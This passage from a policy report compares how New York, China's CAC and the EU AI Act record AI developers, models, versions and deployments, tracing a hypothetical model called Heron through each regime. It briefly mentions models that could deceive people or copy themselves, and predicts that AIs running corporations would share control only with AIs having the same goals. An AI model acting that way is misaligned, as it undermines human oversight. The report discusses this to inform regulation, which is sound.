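A deployment record would give the bank's assistant a thin identity by showing that the bank was running it. A version record does this badly because thousands of people can run exact copies of Heron 3, and all the copies share one entry. That entry leads to Northlake even when someone unconnected to the company controls the copy.

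None of the four units provides thick identity. Suppose the bank's assistant passes hard questions to the start-up's model and repeats the answers. Customers deal with one assistant, but it relies on two sets of weights, and a third company's model could be added at any time. Conversely, two copies of the same weights could be negotiating against each other for rival firms.

The article proposes a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owner would supply the thin identity. The thick identity would develop because an AI in charge of an A-corp's resources would have an incentive to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. This is a prediction about how AIs will respond to incentives, and it depends on their having goals stable enough to protect. If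 it proved right, a court would know whose money to take, but a model registry would still be needed to show which weights the A-corp was running and whether anyone had tested them.

Copying and merging also complicate the registration form. Engineers can merge two models that share a design by averaging their weights. If the start-up merges Heron 3 with another company's fine-tuned Heron, the result has two parents, and a form with one box for the parent model can't record both. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that models will keep learning after release. If every adjustment counted as a new version, such a model would need a new entry every few minutes. The registry would have to record snapshots at fixed intervals instead, so the model in use would always differ slightly from the last one recorded.

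### Who registers a derivative

In New York, probably nobody registers the bank's model or the start-up's. Like the FRONTIER Act, the state's law counts the original training run toward a modified model's total computing power, so the bank's model is a frontier model if Heron 3 is. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Northlake did nearly all the computing behind the bank's model, so the bank is probably not a frontier developer.

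If the bank counts as a frontier developer, the revenue test would not exempt it, because the test counts revenue of every kind. A bank with more than $500 million in revenue would immediately become a large frontier developer and have to file a disclosure statement and write a safety framework. The start-up's position is clearer, since it only rounded the weights and did no training. One penalty clause in section 1428 does refer to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define. The clause presumably applies only to companies that had to file.

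Legislators have also narrowed the law's coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. The earlier version of the Act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The amended definition has no such clause. A distilled Heron need not share any weights with the original, so unless its maker declared where it came from, comparing the two files would reveal no connection with Northlake. California's legislature recognized a related gap. Its law, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

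Northlake cannot register the derivatives itself, because it has no reliable list of who copied the weights. Requiring everyone who alters a model to register it would be excessive, because students fine-tune models for coursework. A more practical rule would require whoever offers an altered model to other people to submit only the parent's identifier, the new version's identifier, the kind of change and a contact. The bank and the start-up could each submit these details in a few minutes. A company that runs an exact copy of Heron 3 would not need a new version entry, because the weights are the same.

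This would be a much lighter duty than the EU's, which can make a company that modifies a model responsible as its provider. It would also leave open who is liable for a harm. New York's Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, so Northlake could still blame the bank's fine-tuning.

A parent field relies on registrants' honesty. A start-up that sells Heron under its own brand may choose not to name it as the parent. Quantizing Heron changes the file's hash, so an inspector who suspected the connection would need another way to compare the models.

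### Linking the records

A registry could keep short, linked records for each unit instead of choosing one. The bank's deployment record would point to a system record, which would point to the bank's version of Heron, then to Heron 3, then to Northlake. A regulator who started with the mortgage complaint would reach Northlake in four steps. A search for every version whose parent was Heron 3 would also find the start-up's, if the start-up had filed. Testers could put the mortgage question to Heron 3 and to the start-up's copy. If neither made the mistake, the regulator could concentrate on the bank. Finance has a link of this kind, a published file that matches the codes for securities with the codes for their issuers.

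Linking doesn't remove the choice entirely, because legislators would still have to decide who files each kind of record and which changes require a new one. Registering deployments also produces far more records than registering developers or models. Suppose 20,000 of Northlake's business customers follow the alias "heron-latest", and Northlake points it at a new version every month. Northlake would have one developer entry and add twelve version entries a year, but its customers' deployment records would change 240,000 times a year, more than any state office could check. A leak would also reveal which banks and hospitals run on which model, giving anyone who found a flaw in Heron 3 a list of targets.

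The state should probably hold only the developer and version records. Companies could keep the system and deployment records for a fixed number of years, labeling each with the identifier of the version in use. The drawback is that when a deployment goes wrong, the company that ran it also holds the evidence. This is less of a concern with a bank, whose supervisors already inspect its books, than with a start-up that no agency inspects.

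New York is well placed to try it. The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, also supervises banks. On 3 December 2026 it began an inquiry into how banks, fintech companies and AI developers deploy and supervise AI agents that act for customers (Faridi 2026, *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks*). The department will soon have a list of developers and could ask banks for records of their deployments, but it has no record of model versions to connect the two. An examiner who found Heron in a New York bank could look up Northlake's owners and telephone number, but not whether this was the version Northlake had tested.

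## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI services

An examiner who found Heron in a Chinese bank would have an official number to look up, which New York's examiner lacks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, requires products that use generative AI to display the name and official number of the model they rely on. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had recorded 1,245 generative AI services, plus 955 applications that call them. The number leads to a public entry for a service and the company behind it. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have each released successive models under the same entry.

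### The layers

The oldest part of the system is an online registry of algorithms. Rules in force since March 2022 cover recommendation algorithms, such as the one that picks the next clip in a short-video app, in services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must report its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment of risks and the text it proposes to publish. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise infers from this deadline that officials first intended to require only a simple notice after launch. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several Chinese lawyers in 2024.

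Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023 and extended the filing duty to software that generates text, speech, images or virtual people, and to companies that supply the technology to others. One model can therefore have two entries. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its app and website, and again as a technical supporter, for the products it sells to businesses.

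The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 only refers providers to the existing registry, but the CAC also set up a second procedure with its own list, and Chinese lawyers began to speak of "dual filing". Bit Wise's interviewees described the older algorithm filing as largely a formality. The national filing for generative AI is much harder, because officials test the model before the public can use it.

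Companies that build on someone else's filed model have an easier route and only register the application with their local CAC office. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a 2026 guide from Sabio, a consultancy that sells help with filings, the route depends mostly on what the company does with the model's weights. A company needs the national filing if it trains a model, fine-tunes one, merges two, or runs its own copy of an open one. It can usually register instead if it calls a filed model through an API and adds only prompts. Applications that call a foreign model not filed in China generally can't be registered.

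| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The totals for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the February figures add to them the increases in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Sabio reports the June totals. The last two rows come from the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registrations rose by 60% between June and October, and filings by 26%. A growing share of the products the CAC lists are applications that other companies have built on filed models, and their behavior can change whenever the underlying model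 does.

### Taking Heron through a filing

If Northlake wanted to offer a Heron chatbot to the public in Shanghai, it would need to file. It would probably set up a Chinese company to apply, because foreign applicants run into difficulties. Apple filed through a Shanghai subsidiary. Northlake's Shanghai engineers could use Heron among themselves without filing, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

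The subsidiary would begin with the algorithm registry. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), lists four documents: a signed undertaking, a statement of how the company assigns responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. Northlake would also name the person responsible for the algorithm's security. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, the review takes up to 30 working days.

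For the national filing, the subsidiary would apply to the CAC's office in Shanghai, where it is incorporated. The CAC has no single public national checklist. Sabio says a normal file includes the intended users and hosting arrangements, a technical description of the model, and the sources, types, languages and scale of the training data, with supporting licenses or contracts. Bit Wise lists five attachments: a safety self-assessment, the service agreement with users, the rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

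Northlake would run the first safety tests itself, following a national standard called GB/T 45654-2025. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the May 2024 draft, which listed 31 risks and called for a bank of 2,000 questions and a refusal rate above 95% on questions that the model ought to refuse. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a rate of at least 97%, because provincial offices often wanted more than the draft required. The final standard also calls for questions that the model should not refuse, so Northlake couldn't pass by making Heron refuse everything.

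Then officials test the model. Northlake would give them accounts, and if they disliked Heron's answers, Northlake's engineers would fine-tune the model and submit it again. Nobody formally fails, but a company can repeat this process for a long time. Bit Wise could not find out exactly what officials ask, but every insider expected content to matter most. Some thought provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought the offices only forwarded the papers to Beijing.

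Each round of fine-tuning produces a new version, so Northlake's initial test report describes a version that the public will never use. Unless Northlake repeats its tests after the last round, the file will contain test scores for one version and approval for another. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's ChinaTalk study of more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, puts the usual wait for approval at two to five months. A developer that replaced Heron twice in six weeks would have newer versions ready before the approval arrived.

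When the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office announces the service, and the national office adds it to a list that it has recently updated every two months. Neither office publishes unsuccessful applications. Northlake must then show the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on the product's details page. A company that registers an application built on Heron must likewise show the model's name, along with either a filing number or the "launch number" from its own registration.

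### One published entry

The entry for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, shows what the public can learn from a filing. The details below come from two Chinese news reports, 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026) and 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026).

| Field | Apple's entry | Use in a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Service name | Apple智能 (Apple Intelligence) | Weak, since one product name can cover several models |
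| Filing number | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | Leads from a product to its entry |
| Filer | Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) | Identifies the company |
| Date filed | 8 July 2026 | Dates the approval, but no particular version |
| Devices | Phones, with tablets and laptops added on 9 November | Shows where the service may run |

The filing number consists of a place, the service's name in romanized Chinese, and digits that appear to begin with a date, 16 June 2025. Older numbers follow a similar pattern, such as Beijing-MathGPT-20231016 for a mathematics model from the education company TAL. If the digits record when Apple applied, the company waited almost 13 months. Nothing in the number is derived from the model, so the number would stay valid even if Apple replaced all of the model's weights.

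The fields are much the same elsewhere in the system. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study by the research firm Trivium China, lists everything the CAC had released about each generative AI tool up to April 2025. Besides the name, number, date, owner and province, some records have a short description, a note of whether the tool serves businesses or consumers, and the app or website that contains it. The list has no version, weight hash, parameter count or training information.

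Apple's entry probably covers more than one model. According to 凤凰网, Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained a language model for China with Alibaba's support. Alibaba has also said that its Qwen model will handle some requests made through Siri and Apple's writing tools. If both are true, a user who got a wrong summary could not tell from the entry whose model wrote it.

In November, Apple needed a new announcement before it could offer the service on a laptop. But judging by how the CAC has treated other developers, Apple could put new weights on the phone without any change to the public entry.

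### The confidential file and the duty to file again

The confidential file is much closer to an identity record. Sabio says it describes the model's architecture, version, foundation model, training and fine-tuning methods, and update procedures. If a Chinese bank fine-tuned Heron 3 and filed the result, the CAC would know which model it came from, but the public would not. New York has no form that records this. Trivium counted 971 tools with "large model" in their names and guessed that most were lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama, but the published records were not enough to confirm this.

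Neither Sabio nor Bit Wise mentions a weight hash among the filing documents. Officials do compare the documents with the product, and Sabio writes that a mismatch is a common cause of delay, for instance when the safety assessment describes a control that doesn't work in the test environment. This comparison can expose a missing filter, but it would be a poor way to detect that Northlake had substituted another Heron with the same filters.

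The rules on changes after filing are vague. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) point out in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that Article 17 requires providers to change or cancel a filing as well as make one. The 2024 draft standard called for a complete new safety assessment after "important model updates and upgrades" but did not define "important". Sabio advises companies to reassess material updates and to complete change procedures whenever the filing information changes. Since the file includes the version, a strict reading would require a change procedure for every new version.

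Developers don't appear to work that way, or if they do, the results aren't public. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry, and that only a few developers filed updates again in 2022 and 2023. The ten or so models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released in 2025, including R1, Qwen-3 and Kimi K2, appear as three entries named DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. In September and October 2026, the CAC reported a change to the filing information of only one of the more than 1,100 services on its list.

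The CAC may know more than it publishes. Bit Wise's sources said officials stay in contact with providers after launch, much as they do when supervising ordinary online platforms. If developers report new versions through those channels, the agency has a version history, but outsiders such as hospitals and courts can see only the public entry.

### What researchers have learned from the records

The records show clearly who offers AI to the public, and where. Trivium counted 3,739 generative tools from roughly 2,000 companies in April 2025, combining the deep synthesis records with the newer list. State-affiliated organizations accounted for about 22% of the tools and foreign companies for 0.5%. Qian, using a later set, found that private companies dominated both model development and deployment. Five provinces accounted for more than 80% of the total, and Beijing is still far ahead. By 28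 October 2026 the city had 325 filed services, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), about a quarter of the national list.

The number of entries is a poor measure of the number of models, however. In Trivium's data, NetEase had 37 records and DeepSeek had three, mostly because NetEase has many apps and subsidiaries. DeepSeek has three entries in Trivium's data but one in Qian's account, probably because Trivium combines the two lists. Baidu's two filings for ERNIE raise the count and DeepSeek's single filing for V3 and R1 lowers it, so the total could be higher or lower than the number of models in use.

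Local governments also pay companies for filings. Qian found dozens of cities offering one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. These rewards give a company with two similar products a reason to file both, and officials who cite the number of local models as evidence of innovation have little reason to object. Some of the growth in the table above may come from these payments, though nobody has measured how much.

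Qian also notes that the system misses models that companies use only internally, military and other non-public research, and services that Chinese companies offer only abroad. ARI's blueprint would close the first of these gaps in the United States by counting internal use as deployment.

### Censorship and record-keeping

Many observers see the system as a means of controlling what chatbots tell people. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, called information control a central goal of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The documents support this view. Whether a service must file depends on its power to influence public opinion, and the list of blocked keywords in the draft standard covered only political risks and discrimination. A technical document from February 2024 contained an instruction for developers to watch for models that could deceive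 people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but the draft that followed three months later did not include it.

The system also serves as a registry. Carnegie's paper described the algorithm registry as a repository of information on how developers train their algorithms, and a Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper said it had evolved into a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance. The CAC enforces the system. According to 解 and 赵, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT in July 2023 because their makers lacked the permits that China required. In 2026 the CAC made failure to file or register a target of a national campaign. By July the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products, according to the law firm digest *人工智能月刊* (植德律师事务所, 2026), although that figure includes other kinds of violation.

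Scholars disagree about whether China's filing system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reports that lawyers have observed that many companies need only register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by refusing to accept it until a model satisfied them. Sheehan seems to be right about chatbots and other public products, because the CAC has to approve them before launch. Zhang's description better fits the older algorithm filing and probably the registration of applications.

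The two readings are compatible, and the censor's priorities help explain the gaps in the record. An official who worries about what the public reads has little interest in a model that never leaves the laboratory. That official also doesn't need to know exactly which weights are running, because keyword filters, monitoring staff and ending a conversation after a refusal all work on the service, whichever model it uses. An official worried about a model's skill at breaking into computer networks has reason to care about both unreleased models and exact weights, because that skill can change with the weights, and someone who steals the file gets the skill without the filters.

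### What a frontier registry could borrow

The displayed number is the easiest feature for other registries to adopt. If Heron had shown a number on screen, the hospital staff who reported its dosing error could have told the regulator which entry to open, and the regulator could have found the supplier and, through the supplier's registration, Northlake. A suffix that changed with every new set of weights would also have shown which version of Heron gave the dose, but China's numbers have no such suffix. A dishonest seller can copy a competitor's number onto a product page, so the number's value also depends on buyers and app stores checking it.

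The distinction between filing and registration is also useful. A company that changes a model's weights has to describe the resulting model to the state, while a company that only calls someone else's model has to name it. Lawmakers elsewhere could adopt this rule without much argument over what counts as a "substantial" modification, but they should not require as much work for each filing. In China, a bank that fine-tunes Heron on its customer calls would need a complete national filing, with test accounts and possibly months of waiting.

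China's filing trigger would work badly for a frontier registry because it depends on who can use a service and leaves out the internal models that matter most. A government that wanted a reliable count of models would also have to avoid rewarding companies for each entry, as the payments per filing in China do.

Testing before launch gives the CAC a chance, which a simple register lacks, to record exactly which model it approves. When officials approve a service, they have a working copy and a file describing its version, and they could ask the developer for a hash of the model's weights with almost no extra work. The hash would identify the approved model and would stop matching the service as soon as the developer replaced that model.

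## The EU's database and notifications for AI models

The European Union already has a form with a place for such a hash. Northlake would fill it in for Heron, keep it in its own files and hand it over only if officials asked. The form helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The act creates two records, and no field connects them. One is a database of AI systems that companies and public bodies use for sensitive purposes such as hiring or border control, and most of it will be public. The other consists of notifications and documents about general-purpose models such as Heron, and nearly all of it is confidential.

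Suppose a software firm in Lyon sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool calls Heron 3 through Northlake's API. The firm would enter the tool in the EU's database, and Northlake would notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, about Heron 3.

### The database of high-risk systems

The database covers the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the courts and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, a company that offers a system for one of these uses must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. A company that concludes its Annex III system is not high-risk, because it poses no significant danger, must still register it. Public authorities must also register their own use of high-risk systems, but private employers don't have to. Systems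 that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

AI in regulated products such as medical devices falls under a different annex and generally isn't registered in this database. If the hospital's dosing assistant counted as a medical device, an investigator would probably have to look for it under the EU's separate device codes.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists 13 items that the provider of a high-risk system must submit and keep up to date:

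- contact details for the provider, for anyone who files on its behalf and for its EU representative;
- the system's trade name, plus "any additional unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace it;
- its intended purpose, and a concise account of the data it uses and how it works;
- its status (in use, withdrawn or recalled) and the EU countries where it is available;
- any certificate from an outside assessor, with a scanned copy;
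- the provider's declaration that the system complies with the Act, and instructions for use;
- a web address for further information, which is optional.

Apart from the trade name, the unambiguous reference is the only field meant to identify the system, and the annex doesn't specify its contents. The Lyon firm could enter a product code, a software version or a hash. A product code that stayed the same for ten years would probably satisfy the rule, since it would still identify the right product. None of the 13 items requires the firm to name the model the system runs on, so it could explain that a language model compares each CV with the job description without mentioning Heron.

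The European Commission has built a prototype of the database. The database's home page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, is labelled "POC", for proof of concept, and the entries look like test data. The *High-risk AI systems* page lists 23 systems, with columns for each system's number (such as HRAIS-237084), name, provider, input data, area of use and status. It has no column for the version.

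The prototype connects systems with the public bodies that use them, which neither New York's register nor China's does. A public authority that registers its use of a system must give the web address of the system's entry. On the European Commission's *Deployments* page, six test users share one system called VisionAI 3000. A chatbot marked "recalled" is also marked that way in the test entry for Germany's federal police. If the real database works this way, anyone who looks up a public body will see whether it is using a recalled product.

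The database should also reliably show who is responsible for a system. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must prove their identity before registering one, although the required documents vary by country.

Most entries will be open to anyone. The European Commission's *Article 71* page says the information should be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could download the entries and compare them from month to month. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Entries in that section omit the certificates, the instructions and the account of how the system works, but keep the trade name and the unambiguous reference. Records of tests under real-world conditions are also closed unless the company agrees to publish them.

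### When registration begins

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

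The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The registration duty is in Section 5, so its date did not move. The database article took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*. Read literally, the Act already requires the Lyon firm to register its tool. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in Section 1 and doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what the firm would register. In the European Commission's timeline, the obligations for Annex III systems also start in December 2027, so registration will probably begin in practice then.

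Many systems will be missing from the database even after that date. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the Lyon firm sells its tool to private employers before December 2027, the tool could stay out of the database for years. Replacing Heron 3 with Heron 4 might count as a significant design change, but the firm might call it routine maintenance.

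According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission's original proposal would have ended registration for systems whose providers judge them not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the duty because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they shortened the form from nine items to seven. Providers no longer have to summarize their reasons for judging a system not to be high-risk or list the countries where it is available. They still have to give the legal condition they rely on and the unambiguous reference.

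### Notifying the Commission about a model

The second record depends on a threshold of computing power. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is as capable as the most advanced models, and classes it as a model "with systemic risk". American laws and bills use a threshold ten times higher. Northlake would have to report only one of the ten Heron models imagined earlier under the FRONTIER Act, but it would have to notify the Commission about all ten, assuming that each had its own large training run.

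According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. Because developers have to reserve computing capacity before they train a large model, they should estimate the total training computation before they start, under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If Northlake planned to train Heron 3 with 6 × 10^25 operations, its notification would be due before the model existed, and there would be no weights to identify.

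The notification needs only the model's estimated computing power to two significant figures, such as 6.0 × 10^25, and an explanation of how the company estimated it. A company can also argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and should then include actual or forecast test results. The Commission strongly advises such a company to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data as well. It will not accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model, and the extra duties apply while it considers the argument. The Commission will therefore probably know most about the models whose developers seek an exemption.

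The Act also tells the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline and doesn't say what the list must show. The duty has applied since August 2025, but no list appears to be public as of early December 2026. A hospital can't look up whether Northlake has notified the Commission about Heron 3. The Lyon firm's CV-ranking tool will have a public entry before the model it uses does.

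Notifications can cover models that the public can't use directly. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. New York's reporting rule would not cover that use. If Northlake kept Heron purely for research, probably neither rule would cover it.

The threshold may change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the AI Act lets officials lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

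### The Model Documentation Form

Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act sets its minimum content and doesn't mention a hash. A hash does appear in a form from a voluntary code, which the European Commission describes on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show that they comply. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signatories can use the form or record the same information in another way.

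The *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each field. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

| Field | What Northlake would enter | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier, any collection the model belongs to, and the names of its public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authenticity | Evidence of origin, such as a hash or a service address | Yes | Yes | No |
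| Dependencies | Names and versions of any models that Northlake modified to make this one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release dates | First release anywhere, and first release in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters | The total number | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | The number of operations | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

The form's example of a unique identifier is "Llama 3.1-405B", Meta's name for one size of one release. This name is more precise than "Llama" but does not identify a specific set of weights. Providers are also asked to list the names of publicly available versions. If Northlake put new weights behind "heron-latest" without giving them their own public name, those weights might never appear on the list.

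The authenticity field is the closest thing in EU law to an identifier that comes from the model itself. The form's suggested evidence is a secure hash if the company distributes the model's files, or the web address of the service if it doesn't. If Northlake published the weights of a small Heron, an official with a copy of the file could compute its hash and compare it with the form. For a Heron available only through an API, the form would contain an address, and Northlake could change the weights behind that address at any time without making the entry inaccurate. Many of the most capable models are available only through such services, so the form's evidence is weakest for the models that worry regulators most. Northlake could also enter a hash of weights it never publishes, but the form asks for evidence only "where available", so it could probably leave that hash out.

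There seems to be no good reason to withhold this evidence from companies that build on a model. The Lyon firm has more reason than anyone to check that it is getting the model Northlake documented. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and the firm already uses the address.

Northlake keeps the completed form. It must give customers such as the Lyon firm their part of the information even if they don't ask. The AI Office gets its part only if it asks, and a national authority must make its request through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary. Chinese officials, by contrast, receive their file before a service launches.

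In principle, the form can serve as a version history. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to updating the documentation when they release a new version of a model, and to keeping the old documentation until ten years after the model went on sale. If every update listed the new version, Northlake's files would show which versions existed during the six weeks before the hospital's complaint. But Northlake keeps the forms, and nobody outside the company receives a dated copy unless the AI Office asks for one.

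Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information or access to a model, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and ask it to withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that builds on a model can also file a complaint. The Lyon firm, for example, could use the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report Northlake if Northlake failed to supply the documentation.

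### When a changed model is still the same model

The Commission's guidelines define a model broadly. A model begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns general abilities from a huge amount of data, and includes any further development by the provider, before or after release. Heron 3.1, a quantized Heron 3 and a Heron 3 that Northlake fine-tuned for programming would all be one model under the guidelines, but three different models under the House of Representatives' discussion draft.

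The guidelines mention distillation as a technique that makes it hard to say where a model begins and ends. If Northlake trained a small Heron on Heron 3's answers, it could call the result part of Heron 3's lifecycle, but the small model may have had its own large pre-training run, which would suggest it is a separate model.

The broad definition works well for supervision, because Northlake can't escape its duties by renaming Heron and must keep assessing the model's risks for as long as people use it. But it also means a new version can fall under an older version's compliance deadline. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. If Northlake first sold Heron 2 in June 2025 and released Heron 2.4 in 2026, it could argue that both versions have until August 2027.

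The definition is much less useful for identifying a model. Under it, the March version of Heron and the version that recommended the wrong dose could legally be "the same model" even if most of their weights differed. An official using that phrase in the hospital's case would have to make clear whether it meant the legal model or the version.

If another company changes the model, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute. Because fine-tuning usually adds no parameters, this amounts to training the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

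Suppose Northlake trained Heron 3 with 6 × 10^25 operations and published the weights. A legal publisher downloads them and trains the model further on court decisions, using 5 × 10^24 operations. The publisher does not become a provider, because it used less than 2 × 10^25 operations, a third of Northlake's total. But if it doesn't know how much compute Northlake used and can't estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same training would then make the publisher the provider of a model with systemic risk, and it would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's dangers. Its duty to document the model would cover only its own changes.

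The publisher's legal position therefore depends on a number that the Model Documentation Form lists for officials but not for companies like the publisher. Northlake could still share the number with the publisher, and probably should.

Few companies will come near either figure. A typical fine-tuning run of 10^23 operations is less than 0.2% of Heron 3's training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test today and says the test is meant mainly for the future. The high thresholds spare students and small firms a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed, as the insecure-code experiment showed. The Commission could still decide that a small training run had changed a model significantly, because the one-third test is only indicative and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

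Most derivatives will therefore not appear in the EU's model records. The dependencies field would be a good place to name a parent model, but only a company that counts as a provider has to document a model, and the bank that fine-tuned Heron 3 for mortgage questions would not count as one. Who counts as the provider is even less certain when a customer fine-tunes through Northlake's API, because the guidelines suggest that whoever controls the weights may count as the one who modified them. Northlake might then have to treat the result as another stage in Heron 3's lifecycle.

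### Following one product through both records

Suppose a public employment agency in Sweden uses the Lyon firm's tool, and an applicant the tool ranked last complains of discrimination. Once registration is running, the applicant could find the agency's entry in the database, follow the link to the tool and learn the Lyon firm's name and address. If a private employer had used the tool, the employer would have no entry, and the applicant would need to know the product's name to look it up.

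Public records lead no further than the Lyon firm. A national authority could ask for the firm's technical documentation, which the Act requires for a high-risk system and which must cover the system's version and any pre-trained components from other companies. That documentation should identify Heron 3. The authority could then ask the AI Office for the relevant parts of Northlake's form, whose introduction anticipates cases like this, where one company provides the system and another the model. This would give the authority a list of version names and, most likely, a service address. It could test the tool as it runs now, but only the firm's and Northlake's logs could show which weights the tool used to rank the applicant.

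The search would be shorter if Northlake had also made the tool. The 2026 amendments generally give the AI Office sole supervision of a system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and its underlying model. The AI Office could then ask Northlake about both, but it would still rely on Northlake's records.

The Commission could link the records without much new law. In its instructions for the database, it could ask providers to include the underlying model and its version in the unambiguous reference, and in its list of models, it could give each one a public number for them to quote. The Lyon firm's entry would then contain its product code, Heron's number and a version name. The Commission probably couldn't make this a separate compulsory field by itself, because the articles on the database aren't among the provisions that the amended Act lets it supplement or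 change.

The Lyon firm would need Northlake's cooperation. The Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and the 2026 amendments added fines for companies that don't comply. The firm could use that agreement to require Northlake to announce every change of weights and supply a hash for each version. Calling a fixed version of Heron would also be sensible, because if the firm's tool used "heron-latest", the firm would have to correct its entry whenever Northlake changed the weights.

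Some firms will object that their choice of model is a commercial secret. But China already requires products to display the name of the model they use, and a tool that helps decide who gets an interview has a weak case for more secrecy. Police and border systems have a stronger case, but their entries are in the closed section, where the reference could name the model without disclosing it to the public.

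## Exact hashes of model weights

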